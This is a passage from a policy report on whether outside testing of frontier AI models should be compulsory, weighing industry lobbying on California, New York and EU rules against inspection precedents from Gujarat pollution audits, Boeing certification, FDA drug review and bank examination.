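Most interviewees worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. The interviews therefore fit Stigler's account of how small groups get their way better than his claim that they want rules that limit competition.

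Most interviewees also did not think that AI policy in the United States had been captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it has been while the debates continue. Birhane, Angius and colleagues are less cautious. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they count 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms. The most common are influence over how people discuss AI, and violations or contested readings of existing law. The count shows how active the industry is, but these mechanisms can operate without changing any rules.

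### How California and New York lost their audit duties

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The bill provoked major lobbying campaigns by the tech industry, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His main stated objection was to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models, not to the audits.

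Newsom then convened the experts who wrote the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, and they recommended third-party audits. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, would have required independent audits from 2030, a date meant to give the auditing industry time to grow. But the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis of the 5 September text, lists the removal of the audit requirement among recent amendments. Other amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for a developer to face the full duties from $100 million to $500 million. The Legislature's analysis of the 2 September text already gives the $500 million figure, so legislators made these changes in more than one round.

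The public record doesn't show who asked for the audits to be dropped. In a hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, said the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and "stakeholders". He said the amendments brought the bill closer to the experts' recommendations, but the experts had recommended audits, so that cannot explain why they were dropped. When a legislator asked why the large platforms had taken no position on the bill, Wiener said he could not speak for them.

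Three trade associations thanked Wiener for the amendments but still opposed the bill. In their letter, they complained that a threshold based on a developer's size would miss small companies with dangerous models, yet the amendments had raised that threshold. They also still considered a $1 million fine excessive. San Francisco Public Press, which investigated the lobbying in both states, asked for records of Wiener's contacts with the industry. Wiener did not respond, and legislative officials refused to release them. California's open-records law exempts lawmakers' correspondence.

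New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. As introduced by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, it would have required large developers to hire outside auditors and report every year to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final law does not require audits. Accounts of the rewrite that followed the bill's passage in June 2025 list the main provisions it removed and do not mention audits, so legislators had probably dropped the requirement by the time they passed the bill. If so, the big campaign against the bill in the second half of 2025 came too late to explain the change, though earlier lobbying might.

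Other parts of the bill changed during that campaign. In December Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text with a near copy of California's SB 53, according to sources cited in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). City & State (2025) reported that legislative leaders strengthened her version before she signed it. They kept a deadline of 72 hours for reporting serious incidents, compared with 15 days in California. The follow-up bill, which became law on 27 March 2026 according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), cut the penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. It also removed a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

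Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that "we felt a lot of pressure from the VC community" (venture capitalists) during the negotiations, and confirmed that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach. Neither fact shows why she insisted. Opponents of the bill had helped Hochul raise money for her re-election, but so had Bores, who co-hosted a dinner that brought in nearly $250,000. She may also simply have wanted developers to face the same rules in New York and California. The stronger bill did not survive, although 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received supported it.

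### External evaluation in the EU's Code of Practice

In the European Union, a duty to bring in outside testers survived heavy lobbying. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reports that the first draft asked for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of models with systemic risk, the EU's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

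The second draft would have given external evaluators, on request, enough time, computing power and engineering support, along with "non-restrictive" access. Microsoft objected in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* that this went far beyond existing practice, and asked the drafters to recognise other methods, such as bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws.

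The third draft appeared in March 2025 and still called for external assessment before and after release. Some industry bodies called this "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft asked for the Code to encourage external assessment rather than require it. It pointed out that the AI Act allows internal testing, that qualified assessors are few, and that nobody has settled how to judge the quality of their tests. Microsoft wanted the Code to encourage external assessment before release only if the model posed more risk than existing ones, the company lacked sufficient expertise of its own, and the company could find qualified assessors. The Bundestag lobby register's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025) shows that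 Microsoft sent both papers to the German economics ministry, in February and April.

The final Code, published in July, requires signatories to use independent external evaluators. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki describes two exemptions. A signatory can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator. These look much like the first and third of Microsoft's conditions. Microsoft did not get its second condition, which would have let a company avoid outside evaluation by pointing to its own experts, and it also failed to make the duty optional.

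The drafters may have thought of the exemptions without Microsoft, because a company can't hire an evaluator when none is available, and testing a nearly identical model twice wastes scarce experts' time. Still, developers had many chances to make their case. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote that the European Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of a process involving nearly 1,000 participants. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported a similar complaint by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, and that the American government had also written to the Commission opposing the Code. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reported that others praised the process for including so many groups but said its speed and technical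 difficulty made it hard to take part.

### Whether lobbying caused the changes

| Text | Proposed duty | What happened to it | Evidence that lobbying was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yearly outside audits from 2026 | Ended with the veto | Heavy lobbying came first, but Newsom gave a different reason |
| SB 53 | Independent audits from 2030 | Removed by 5 September 2025 | Lobbyists had complained about early drafts, but the records are closed |
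| RAISE Act | Outside auditors and yearly reports | Removed, probably before June 2025 | Gounardes described pressure, but over later changes |
| EU Code | Independent testing before release | Kept, with two exemptions | The exemptions resemble Microsoft's conditions |

Showing that lobbying caused one of these changes would require a request that matches the change, evidence that the person who made the change acted on that request, and some reason to think the change would not have happened anyway. None of the four cases provides all three. SB 53 looks most like capture, because the audits disappeared in closed negotiations and against the experts' advice. However, legislators might have dropped them to get Newsom's signature after his veto the year before. Even then, it would be unclear whether developers had persuaded Newsom.

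Weakening a rule can also improve it. If there are too few competent auditors, requiring firms to hire one could produce many worthless certificates. Microsoft had an obvious interest in pointing out the shortage, but the shortage may still be real. Legislators had already allowed for this in SB 53 by delaying the audits until 2030, so the shortage alone is a poor reason to remove them altogether.

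The European case is evidence against the strongest form of the lobbying argument, that firms nearly always get what they want. It also supports the fourth premise, because a testing duty can stay in force while its exemptions determine how often it applies. A developer that persuades officials to interpret "similarly safe" broadly may avoid much of the outside testing without any change to the Code.

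### Lobbying and campaign money

The largest sums that San Francisco Public Press found came from people and companies that oppose strict AI laws. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections), had more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Its targets included Bores, who was running for Congress. Meta put $65 million into two super PACs that mostly support pro-technology candidates in California and fight AI legislation. In New York, the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz also supports, spent more than $100,000 on digital ads in the weeks before Hochul's decision.

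California's lobbying records show that Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying over SB 53, the bill it eventually endorsed. The dinner that Bores co-hosted for Hochul also counts as support for stricter rules, since it drew well-known AI experts. In June 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts against a federal ban on state AI laws.

These figures are hard to compare because a super PAC's fund covers many races and issues, while Anthropic's $200,000 paid for lobbying on a single bill. Most of the figures also date from before the 2026 midterm campaign began. They suggest that opponents of strict laws had far more money at the end of 2025, but they cannot show how much those opponents spent specifically to avoid outside testing. Direct lobbying in Washington was similarly lopsided. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had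 hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI there in 2023.

### Firms also lobby to keep testing voluntary

Most of this money went into fighting laws that did not yet exist, which is the most serious problem for the lobbying argument. No American statute required outside testing when Leading the Future was founded. In the invented example, a developer would pay up to $30 million per launch to reduce the chance of a 30-day review, even before any law passed. Developers have reason to lobby once a mandate becomes likely enough to worry about. Keeping testing voluntary therefore doesn't stop the lobbying, because the industry must persuade each new legislature not to require testing.

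Developers also help write the rules for voluntary testing, as they did with the White House's private framework. The administration had earlier considered asking a working group of officials and industry executives how the government should vet new models. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected that a group designed with the companies under review could not be independent enough.

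Under many voluntary deals, the developer sets the terms of testing, so it has no reason to lobby over them. OpenAI, for example, largely decided what its outside assessors would examine in November 2026. If Congress or an agency had made that decision, OpenAI would have had to lobby for the terms it wanted. The amount of lobbying is therefore a bad measure of how much influence firms have.

Compulsory testing could still increase lobbying. Once a law exists, officials have to write detailed rules and revise them as models change, and each revision gives firms another chance to lobby. If an agency can choose between a 20-day and a 30-day review, the shorter review is worth $100 million per launch to the developer in the example. But some firms may stop fighting the rules once they have paid to comply, and one expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought companies wanted stable rules.

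Moving the lobbying from legislators to agency officials could help or hurt. American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, accept comments and explain their decision. California's legislators did less than this when they dropped the audits from SB 53. But agency rules are technical, and fewer members of the public follow them. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied almost 1,700 comments on American federal rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that agencies appeared to change their final rules to suit businesses, but not other commenters. This does not prove capture, because businesses may have sent more useful comments, but it suggests that an open procedure alone will not give the public equal influence.

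A badly written law can also do damage that a bad voluntary deal cannot, because it may lead the public to believe that a weak test is sufficient and may be hard to repeal. Voluntary terms improved within months in the autumn of 2026, when developers needed credible evaluators, whereas a weak statute might have kept the terms weak for years. The comparison between compulsory and voluntary testing therefore depends less on whether firms lobby than on whether the rules they help to write are worse than the terms they would otherwise set themselves.

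### Why some developers want binding rules

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, and a year earlier Anthropic had supported SB 53. A company may support such laws because it thinks AI is dangerous. In its letter on SB 53, Anthropic argued that without the law, developers might be tempted to cut back their safety work and disclosures to compete. Safety work takes a careful developer time that a careless one saves, and a law that binds both removes that disadvantage.

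The same law can also burden a rival. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they spend little more while their competitors have to catch up. Anthropic wrote in a letter that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. A developer could have written that out of concern for safety or to burden its rivals. Anthropic was also describing the bill after amendments had removed the audits, so the letter doesn't show whether it would have accepted a compulsory auditor.

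*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI companies are unlikely to lobby mainly against rivals, because technology companies have rarely sought legal barriers against competitors in recent decades. It presents a greater concern that other groups threatened by AI, including lawyers, doctors' employers and media companies, might press a central regulator to protect their business. A pre-release review would give these groups a process to lobby over, and their influence could distort the test as badly as capture by the firms being tested.

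Developers may also want a federal law to override state ones. The Great American AI Act, the draft bill that would license auditors, would combine new federal duties with a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A developer might accept an outside audit if it meant dealing with one government instead of many.

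Wanting a national standard is not suspicious in itself, since both sponsors of the RAISE Act told Transformer in October 2025 that they would have preferred a federal law. One of them, Bores, added that "the optimal version is one that exists". Congress could learn more about developers' motives by putting the audit duty and the ban on state laws in separate bills and seeing which the developers support.

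## What compulsory inspection did in other industries

No AI testing law has been in force long enough to show how testers behave under one. But governments have required outside inspection of factories, aircraft, drugs and banks for decades. A firm in these industries cannot turn its inspectors away, but it may still influence them by paying them, lending them staff, negotiating their deadlines or working beside them for years.

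### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays a private audit firm. The firm's staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. A factory that submits no audit can lose its water and electricity.

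The state's High Court, which created the system, had tried to limit conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running, and the board could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. These safeguards achieved little. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all described the audits as unreliable. A factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). That was often less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably never took them.

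The board itself went looking for researchers to help reform the system in 2009, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by the research network that ran the experiment. The sample was 473 factories in and around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The law required audits of all of them. The researchers left 240 under the old system and put 233 under a new one, chosen at random, with four changes:

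1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

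Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system, which showed how inaccurate the ordinary audits were.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| The engineers' own particle readings that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

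"Just under" here means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. The engineers' readings were widely spread, and 59 per cent of those from the old system were over the limit, whereas auditors had reported only 7 per cent over it. This ruled out two possible explanations for the cluster just under the limit. One was innocent, that factories were cleaning up just enough to comply. The other was capture of the rules, with officials setting the limit where factories could narrowly meet it.

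Emissions from factories under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, which J-PAL puts at 28 per cent. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. Duflo and colleagues think they did so because the board saves its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, and these factories could no longer hide their emissions.

The experiment comes close to showing what the same tester would have written if it had not depended on the company it was testing. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor with itself across the two years and found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a factory that had not chosen it. The false reports therefore came mostly from the auditors' dependence on the factories, not from a few dishonest audit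 firms.

The effect of each of the four changes is harder to determine because the researchers introduced them as a package. They argue that none would have worked well alone. Auditors whom factories cannot choose may still take bribes if nobody checks their readings, and checks may not stop auditors from seeking a reputation for leniency if factories hire them. Higher pay alone was probably not enough, since the researchers estimated that a proper audit cost about 26,000 rupees more, while average pay rose by only 21,000. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect, but the researchers had not randomised that change.

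A voluntary scheme would probably have done worse for the public, even with honest auditors, because the factories that most needed an audit had the most to lose from one and would not have volunteered. Even though the law required audits, around 30 per cent of the sample failed to submit one in a given year. But a publicly funded tester that needs permission, such as AISI, is probably a better source of information than an ordinary Gujarat auditor was before the reform. Legal compulsion meant that most factories had an audit report, but nearly three in ten of the readings were false in the factory's favour.

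The result should carry over to AI wherever a law lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. The remedy may carry over less well if AI testers write few reports. If each factory has a 20 per cent chance of a repeat visit, a team that audits 15 factories, the legal maximum, has about a 3.5 per cent chance of escaping every check. At the same rate, an AI tester that writes three reports a year would have a 51 per cent chance. With so few reports, somebody would have to check nearly all of them.

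AI is easier to check than a factory in one respect, because a developer can save an exact copy of a model and a second tester can examine the same version months later. A factory's pollution changes from day to day, so an auditor and an engineer who measure it ten days apart can get different results even if both are honest. Two testers of the same model may still disagree about what their results mean, because AI has few agreed limits like those for particles in the air.

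### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

American law forbids the sale of a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified it. This kind of compulsory review before release gives a regulator more power over a product than any other kind of testing. But the FAA has too few staff to check everything on a modern aircraft, and the law lets it delegate the work to qualified people outside the agency. It has done so for more than 50 years, and other countries' aviation authorities do it too.

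Under a programme the FAA created in 2005, a manufacturer runs a unit of its own employees who carry out inspections and approve designs on the agency's behalf. At Boeing these employees were called authorised representatives. The Transportation Department's inspector general warned in 2012 that the programme had significantly reduced the FAA's role in approving each employee for this work.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX under this system in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed within five months of each other, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor caused new flight-control software, known as MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) presents the findings of an 18-month investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

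In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA was supposed to delegate routine features and keep the new and safety-critical ones, but the committee concluded that it had delegated some work it should have kept.

That same November, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives, who were supposed to act for the government while Boeing paid their salaries. Thirty-nine per cent said they had experienced "undue pressure", though the figure does not show how many gave in to it. The committee obtained the survey from a whistleblower.

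The committee also found several cases in which representatives knew something important about safety and did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. Business Jet Traveler, a trade magazine, describes cases from the committee's report in which a representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016. The FAA did not hear of them, and Boeing made no adequate change to the design. These employees did not soften their findings, but they reported them to Boeing when they should have told the FAA.

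According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, senior FAA managers overruled the agency's technical experts in Boeing's favour over a rudder cable on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In a February 2020 draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 56 per cent of those in the certification service thought outside influence on the agency was too strong and was affecting safety.

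The committee called this "regulatory capture". On Carpenter and Moss's definition, the best evidence of capture is that experts were overruled, because those decisions favoured the manufacturer and departed from the FAA's clear duty to protect passengers. The growth of delegation is weaker evidence. Aircraft had become more complicated and the FAA was short of staff, so an agency free of company influence might also have delegated a great deal. The committee examined no other manufacturer, so it is hard to tell how much of the trouble came from the programme and how much from Boeing.

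A voluntary arrangement would hardly have done better, because Boeing would have chosen what to show the FAA and Boeing employees would still have done most of the checking. But the compulsory system had one disadvantage, which was that people trusted the certificate. After the crashes, both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee thought a long run of safe years had led both to equate compliance with safety.

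Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law kept delegation but required the FAA to approve new representatives individually. It also prohibited manufacturers' supervisors from interfering with the representatives' work and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the agency. These rules addressed both interference and nondisclosure on paper, but Boeing still pays the representatives.

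Legislators could repeat the mistake made with the FAA by giving a small AI agency a very large duty. If Congress told CAISI to review every frontier model before release but didn't give it a much larger budget, it might have to accept most of the evidence from developers' own safety teams, and within a few years those teams could be doing the review. Embedded evaluators, unlike those teams, are not the developer's employees, but this matters less if the developer pays them.

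The MAX is also relevant to the exemption in the European Code of Practice for models "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The FAA certified the MAX by amending an existing certificate, as the twelfth derivative of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967. The part of the design that proved fatal was new, although most of the rest was familiar. A new AI model can likewise resemble its predecessor in most respects but differ in one that affects its safety.

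### Fees and deadlines in drug review

A drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and it cannot take the application to a more lenient agency. But since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies have paid for much of the review through fees. They owe the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so the conflict of interest is less direct than in Gujarat, where an auditor who displeased the factory could lose the next job.

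In return for the money, the FDA promised to decide on 90 per cent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, according to *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, a 2008 news summary by KFF Health News. No law forces the agency to meet these deadlines. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

The FDA has a strong reason to meet its performance goals. The law that lets it collect fees from drug companies expires every five years, and before each renewal FDA officials negotiate the goals with the industry's trade associations. The FDA also has to consult patients' and consumers' groups, but those groups don't pay the fees. If the agency missed its goals by a wide margin, it would face unhappy companies at the next negotiation and could lose money that pays its reviewers. No single company can punish the FDA this way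 for a severe decision, but the industry as a whole has some influence over how long the agency can take.

*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals clustered just before the FDA's review deadlines. Manufacturers later withdrew drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline for safety reasons more often than other drugs, and the FDA more often added its most serious warning to their labels. In the original paper, the odds of a safety withdrawal were more than five times as high for these drugs, but the data included so few withdrawals that the margin of error was enormous.

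FDA staff wrote to the journal that some of the data were wrong and that the agency's records did not show the pattern. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected their data and stood by their conclusion. The bunching before deadlines is therefore better established than the size of the risk. Difficult applications could also explain the risk without any haste, since they take longer and so are more likely to reach the deadline, and the drugs in them may have been riskier from the start.

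Even if haste caused some of the harm, that would not mean the industry had captured the FDA. Patients also suffer when a good drug arrives a year late, and a legislature may reasonably accept more risk to avoid that delay. The process for setting the deadlines looks most like capture, because the companies under review help decide how long the review may last.

Patients would have been worse off if the FDA's review of the sedative thalidomide had been voluntary. Under a 1938 law, a new drug could go on sale if the FDA did not object within 60 days. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a newly hired reviewer, received an application for thalidomide, which was already on sale in Europe. She repeatedly judged the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The company complained to her superiors, but they did not take the application away from her. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had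 linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected thousands of children. The company could have ended a voluntary review after Kelsey's first refusal.

Kelsey needed both the legal power to delay a product and the freedom to use that power. An AI tester with the same power would have much less time. A ten-month review could outlast the commercial life of many models, so developers would press for a deadline of weeks, and for a rule that lets them release the model if the deadline passes. FDA reviewers mostly examine trials that companies have run to an agreed pattern, so a rushed reviewer still has data but reads it less carefully. AI testers often have to devise their own experiments, and under a short deadline they may not collect the data at all.

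### Bank examiners who did not need permission

Examiners at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had almost everything that supporters of compulsory AI testing ask for. The law gave them access to the books of the banks they supervised. Some worked full time at those banks, but the Fed paid their salaries. Banks elect six of the New York Fed's nine directors, but the directors do not supervise banks.

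After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a Columbia University finance professor and former banker, to find out why its supervisors had not done more. In a confidential 2009 report, Beim described staff who were afraid to contradict their superiors and who sought consensus until their concerns were weakened. He also wrote that examiners deferred too much to the banks, which made them slower to look for problems and less forceful in following them up. One interviewee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." The commission that investigated the crisis for Congress later made the report public.

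Beim interviewed people after a disaster, when it is easy to remember having had doubts. His report also has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether examiners elsewhere were bolder. But its findings are consistent with Kwak's account of cultural capture, and it came from inside the institution, which had little to gain from such a conclusion.

In the earlier model's terms, these examiners had almost no chance of losing access (p) but a real chance of getting less help (d), because an examiner who works in a bank every day relies on its staff to explain what the documents mean. The model leaves out other possible influences on examiners. Some may have deferred to bankers because they admired them or assumed that people paid so much must understand the risks. Others may have feared their own managers more than the bank.

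Most examiners deferred to the banks they inspected. If the banks had been free to refuse examiners, they could also have got rid of the few who did not defer. The law was therefore worth having, but it did not change the examiners' outlook. Moving examiners between banks every year or two might have helped, but each bank would have lost examiners who had just learned how it worked.

Bank examination is the closest of the four cases to METR's embedded team at Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues' argument for working on the premises would have applied equally well to the bank examiners. A law that guaranteed METR's place at Anthropic would protect the team from expulsion but not from gradually adopting Anthropic's point of view.

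### Why the famous cases make compulsion look worse

These cases are a biased sample. An unsafe aircraft or a bank collapse can prompt an 18-month congressional investigation or a commissioned report by a professor. Compulsory inspections that work leave little record, so a set of well-known examples will contain mostly failures.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure notes that American airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, while operating more than ten million flights a year. The FAA was delegating heavily throughout that period. Better engines, training and air traffic control account for much of this record, so it does not prove that delegation was safe. But anyone who judged the certification system by the MAX alone would badly underestimate it.

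The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, has kept a strong reputation for independence under a compulsory regime. It has a legal right to investigate, so it doesn't need an invitation from a manufacturer or an airline. After a battery caught fire on a Boeing 787 in Boston in 2013, the board found that Boeing's safety assessment had left out the most severe effects of such a fire, and that the Federal Aviation Administration had failed to notice the omission. A board inclined to protect either the manufacturer or another federal agency would not have made both findings.

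Several things probably help the board stay independent. It does not certify aircraft, so a harsh report does not expose its own earlier mistakes. It has been separate from the Transportation Department, which contains the FAA, since the 1970s. It publishes its reports but cannot order anybody to follow its recommendations, so manufacturers have less reason to dispute every sentence. The board still relies partly on industry knowledge, because manufacturers' engineers take part in its investigations. One report about a battery is also too little evidence to judge half a century of the board's work.

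METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was the closest thing in AI to an NTSB inquiry, but the NTSB would have set its own dates and questions. If NTSB investigations were voluntary, the board could investigate only the accidents that manufacturers agreed to. However, the NTSB does its independent work after an accident. Its investigators might not stay as detached if they had to approve aircraft before the first flight and the manufacturer's delivery dates depended on their approval.

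### How far the comparison reaches

Older industries offer reassurance to developers who object that outside testing would expose their secrets. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information, under tight controls, to financial auditors, prospective buyers and hackers hired to test their security. They also observe that leading AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains.

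The comparison between AI and other industries is weaker on inspection methods. An inspector can be independent only if others have a standard for recognising a bad inspection.

| Inspection | What inspectors compare the results with | How somebody could check the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Factory pollution | A numerical limit for each pollutant | Repeat the reading within days |
| Aircraft | Detailed design rules | Re-examine the design, or wait for problems in service |
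| New drugs | Evidence of benefit and harm from trials | Reanalyse the trials, or watch for harm to patients |
| Banks | Capital rules, with much left to judgment | Send a second team, or wait for a downturn |
| AI models | A few thresholds, mostly the developers' own | Test a saved copy, though testers may disagree on method |

Gujarat had the most exact standard, which let Duflo and colleagues count the auditors' lies. They warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. In AI audits, researchers would often be unable to tell whether an auditor who found a model safe was lying, mistaken or right. Independence matters more in such a field because errors are harder to catch, but it is also harder to verify, and harder to reward because a bonus for accuracy requires somebody to know the right answer.

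Findings about AI models also go out of date sooner than findings about aircraft. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a verification should apply only to the version and setting the evaluator examined, and that a new version needs a new review. An airliner's design may stay in service for decades, so a slow and expensive inspection is worthwhile because it covers thousands of flights. If legislators copied that inspection for AI, testers might spend most of their time on models that customers had already stopped using.

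The number of firms also affects enforcement. Gujarat's board could disconnect a polluting factory without much effect on the state's economy, and about a tenth of the factories that submitted audits in the experiment had lost their utilities at least once in the year before it began. Governments are more careful with a company like Boeing. In 2015 the FAA settled 13 enforcement cases with Boeing for $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if the company broke the agreement. Boeing's gross profits over the years in question exceeded $80 billion. A leading AI developer, which its government sees as a strategic asset, is more like Boeing than a textile mill, and the government could be just as reluctant to act on an honest report about its models.

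## Which legal designs leave testers most independent

Inspection laws in other industries guaranteed entry but often let the firm decide who inspected, who paid, or how long the inspection took. AI laws and bills divide control over these decisions in several ways, and most have not yet led to any tests.

The EU's AI Act, the oldest of the three laws, lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself under Article 92. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on such models since 2 August 2026. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, but its annual audits start only in 2028. California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

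Two federal proposals are still bills. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a House vote in December. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Both bills lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027, though their sponsors could reintroduce them.

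| Arrangement | Access | Choice of tester | Payment | Scope and method | Publication | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's voluntary deals | Developer | Developer | Taxpayer | AISI, within the access it gets | AISI, subject to the deal | Developer |
| CAISI's voluntary deals | Developer, under pressure from officials | Developer, under the same pressure | Taxpayer | CAISI, partly under classified rules | Officials | Developer in law, officials in practice |
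| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Commission | Commission | Taxpayer | Commission | Commission, within secrecy rules | Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer, once it has signed | Developer | Developer | Developer and evaluator, within the Code | Mostly developer | Developer, with the Commission watching |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Developer | Developer | Law, plus the developer's own safety plan | Developer, within limits on redaction | Developer, unless it has broken the law |
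| California SB 813 | Developer | Developer, from a state list | Whoever orders the test | Contract, within state requirements | Contract, within state requirements | Developer |
| FRONTIER Act (IVOs) | Law | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | IVO, under a plan the Commerce Department approves | Developer, with official review of redactions | Developer, except in an emergency |
| American AI Security Act | Law | Congress, which names the tester | Taxpayer | Government | Government | Government, if it meets the deadline |

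When the developer neither chooses nor pays the tester, a government does both. Under the current legal texts, legislators who want testers to be free of developers' influence would therefore have to accept testers who depend on politicians.

### Compulsory auditors whom the developer hires

Kalkar and colleagues list the American laws and bills on independent AI verification as of October 2026. Illinois is the only state on their list that makes developers undergo an audit. The engrossed text of its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version the governor signed, applies this duty to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must hire a competent third-party auditor every year. The developer may pay the auditor but may not tie the payment to the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

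That last rule would stop a developer from hiring a firm it partly owns. It is less clear whether the rule covers a firm that also sells the developer other services or runs a joint business with it, as Accenture does with Anthropic. If "financial interest" means only shares, an auditor could still lose a lot by writing a severe report.

The auditor must get all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, unredacted. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking, and an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputes. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy, so officials who suspect that a redaction hides something serious initially have only the text that the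 public has.

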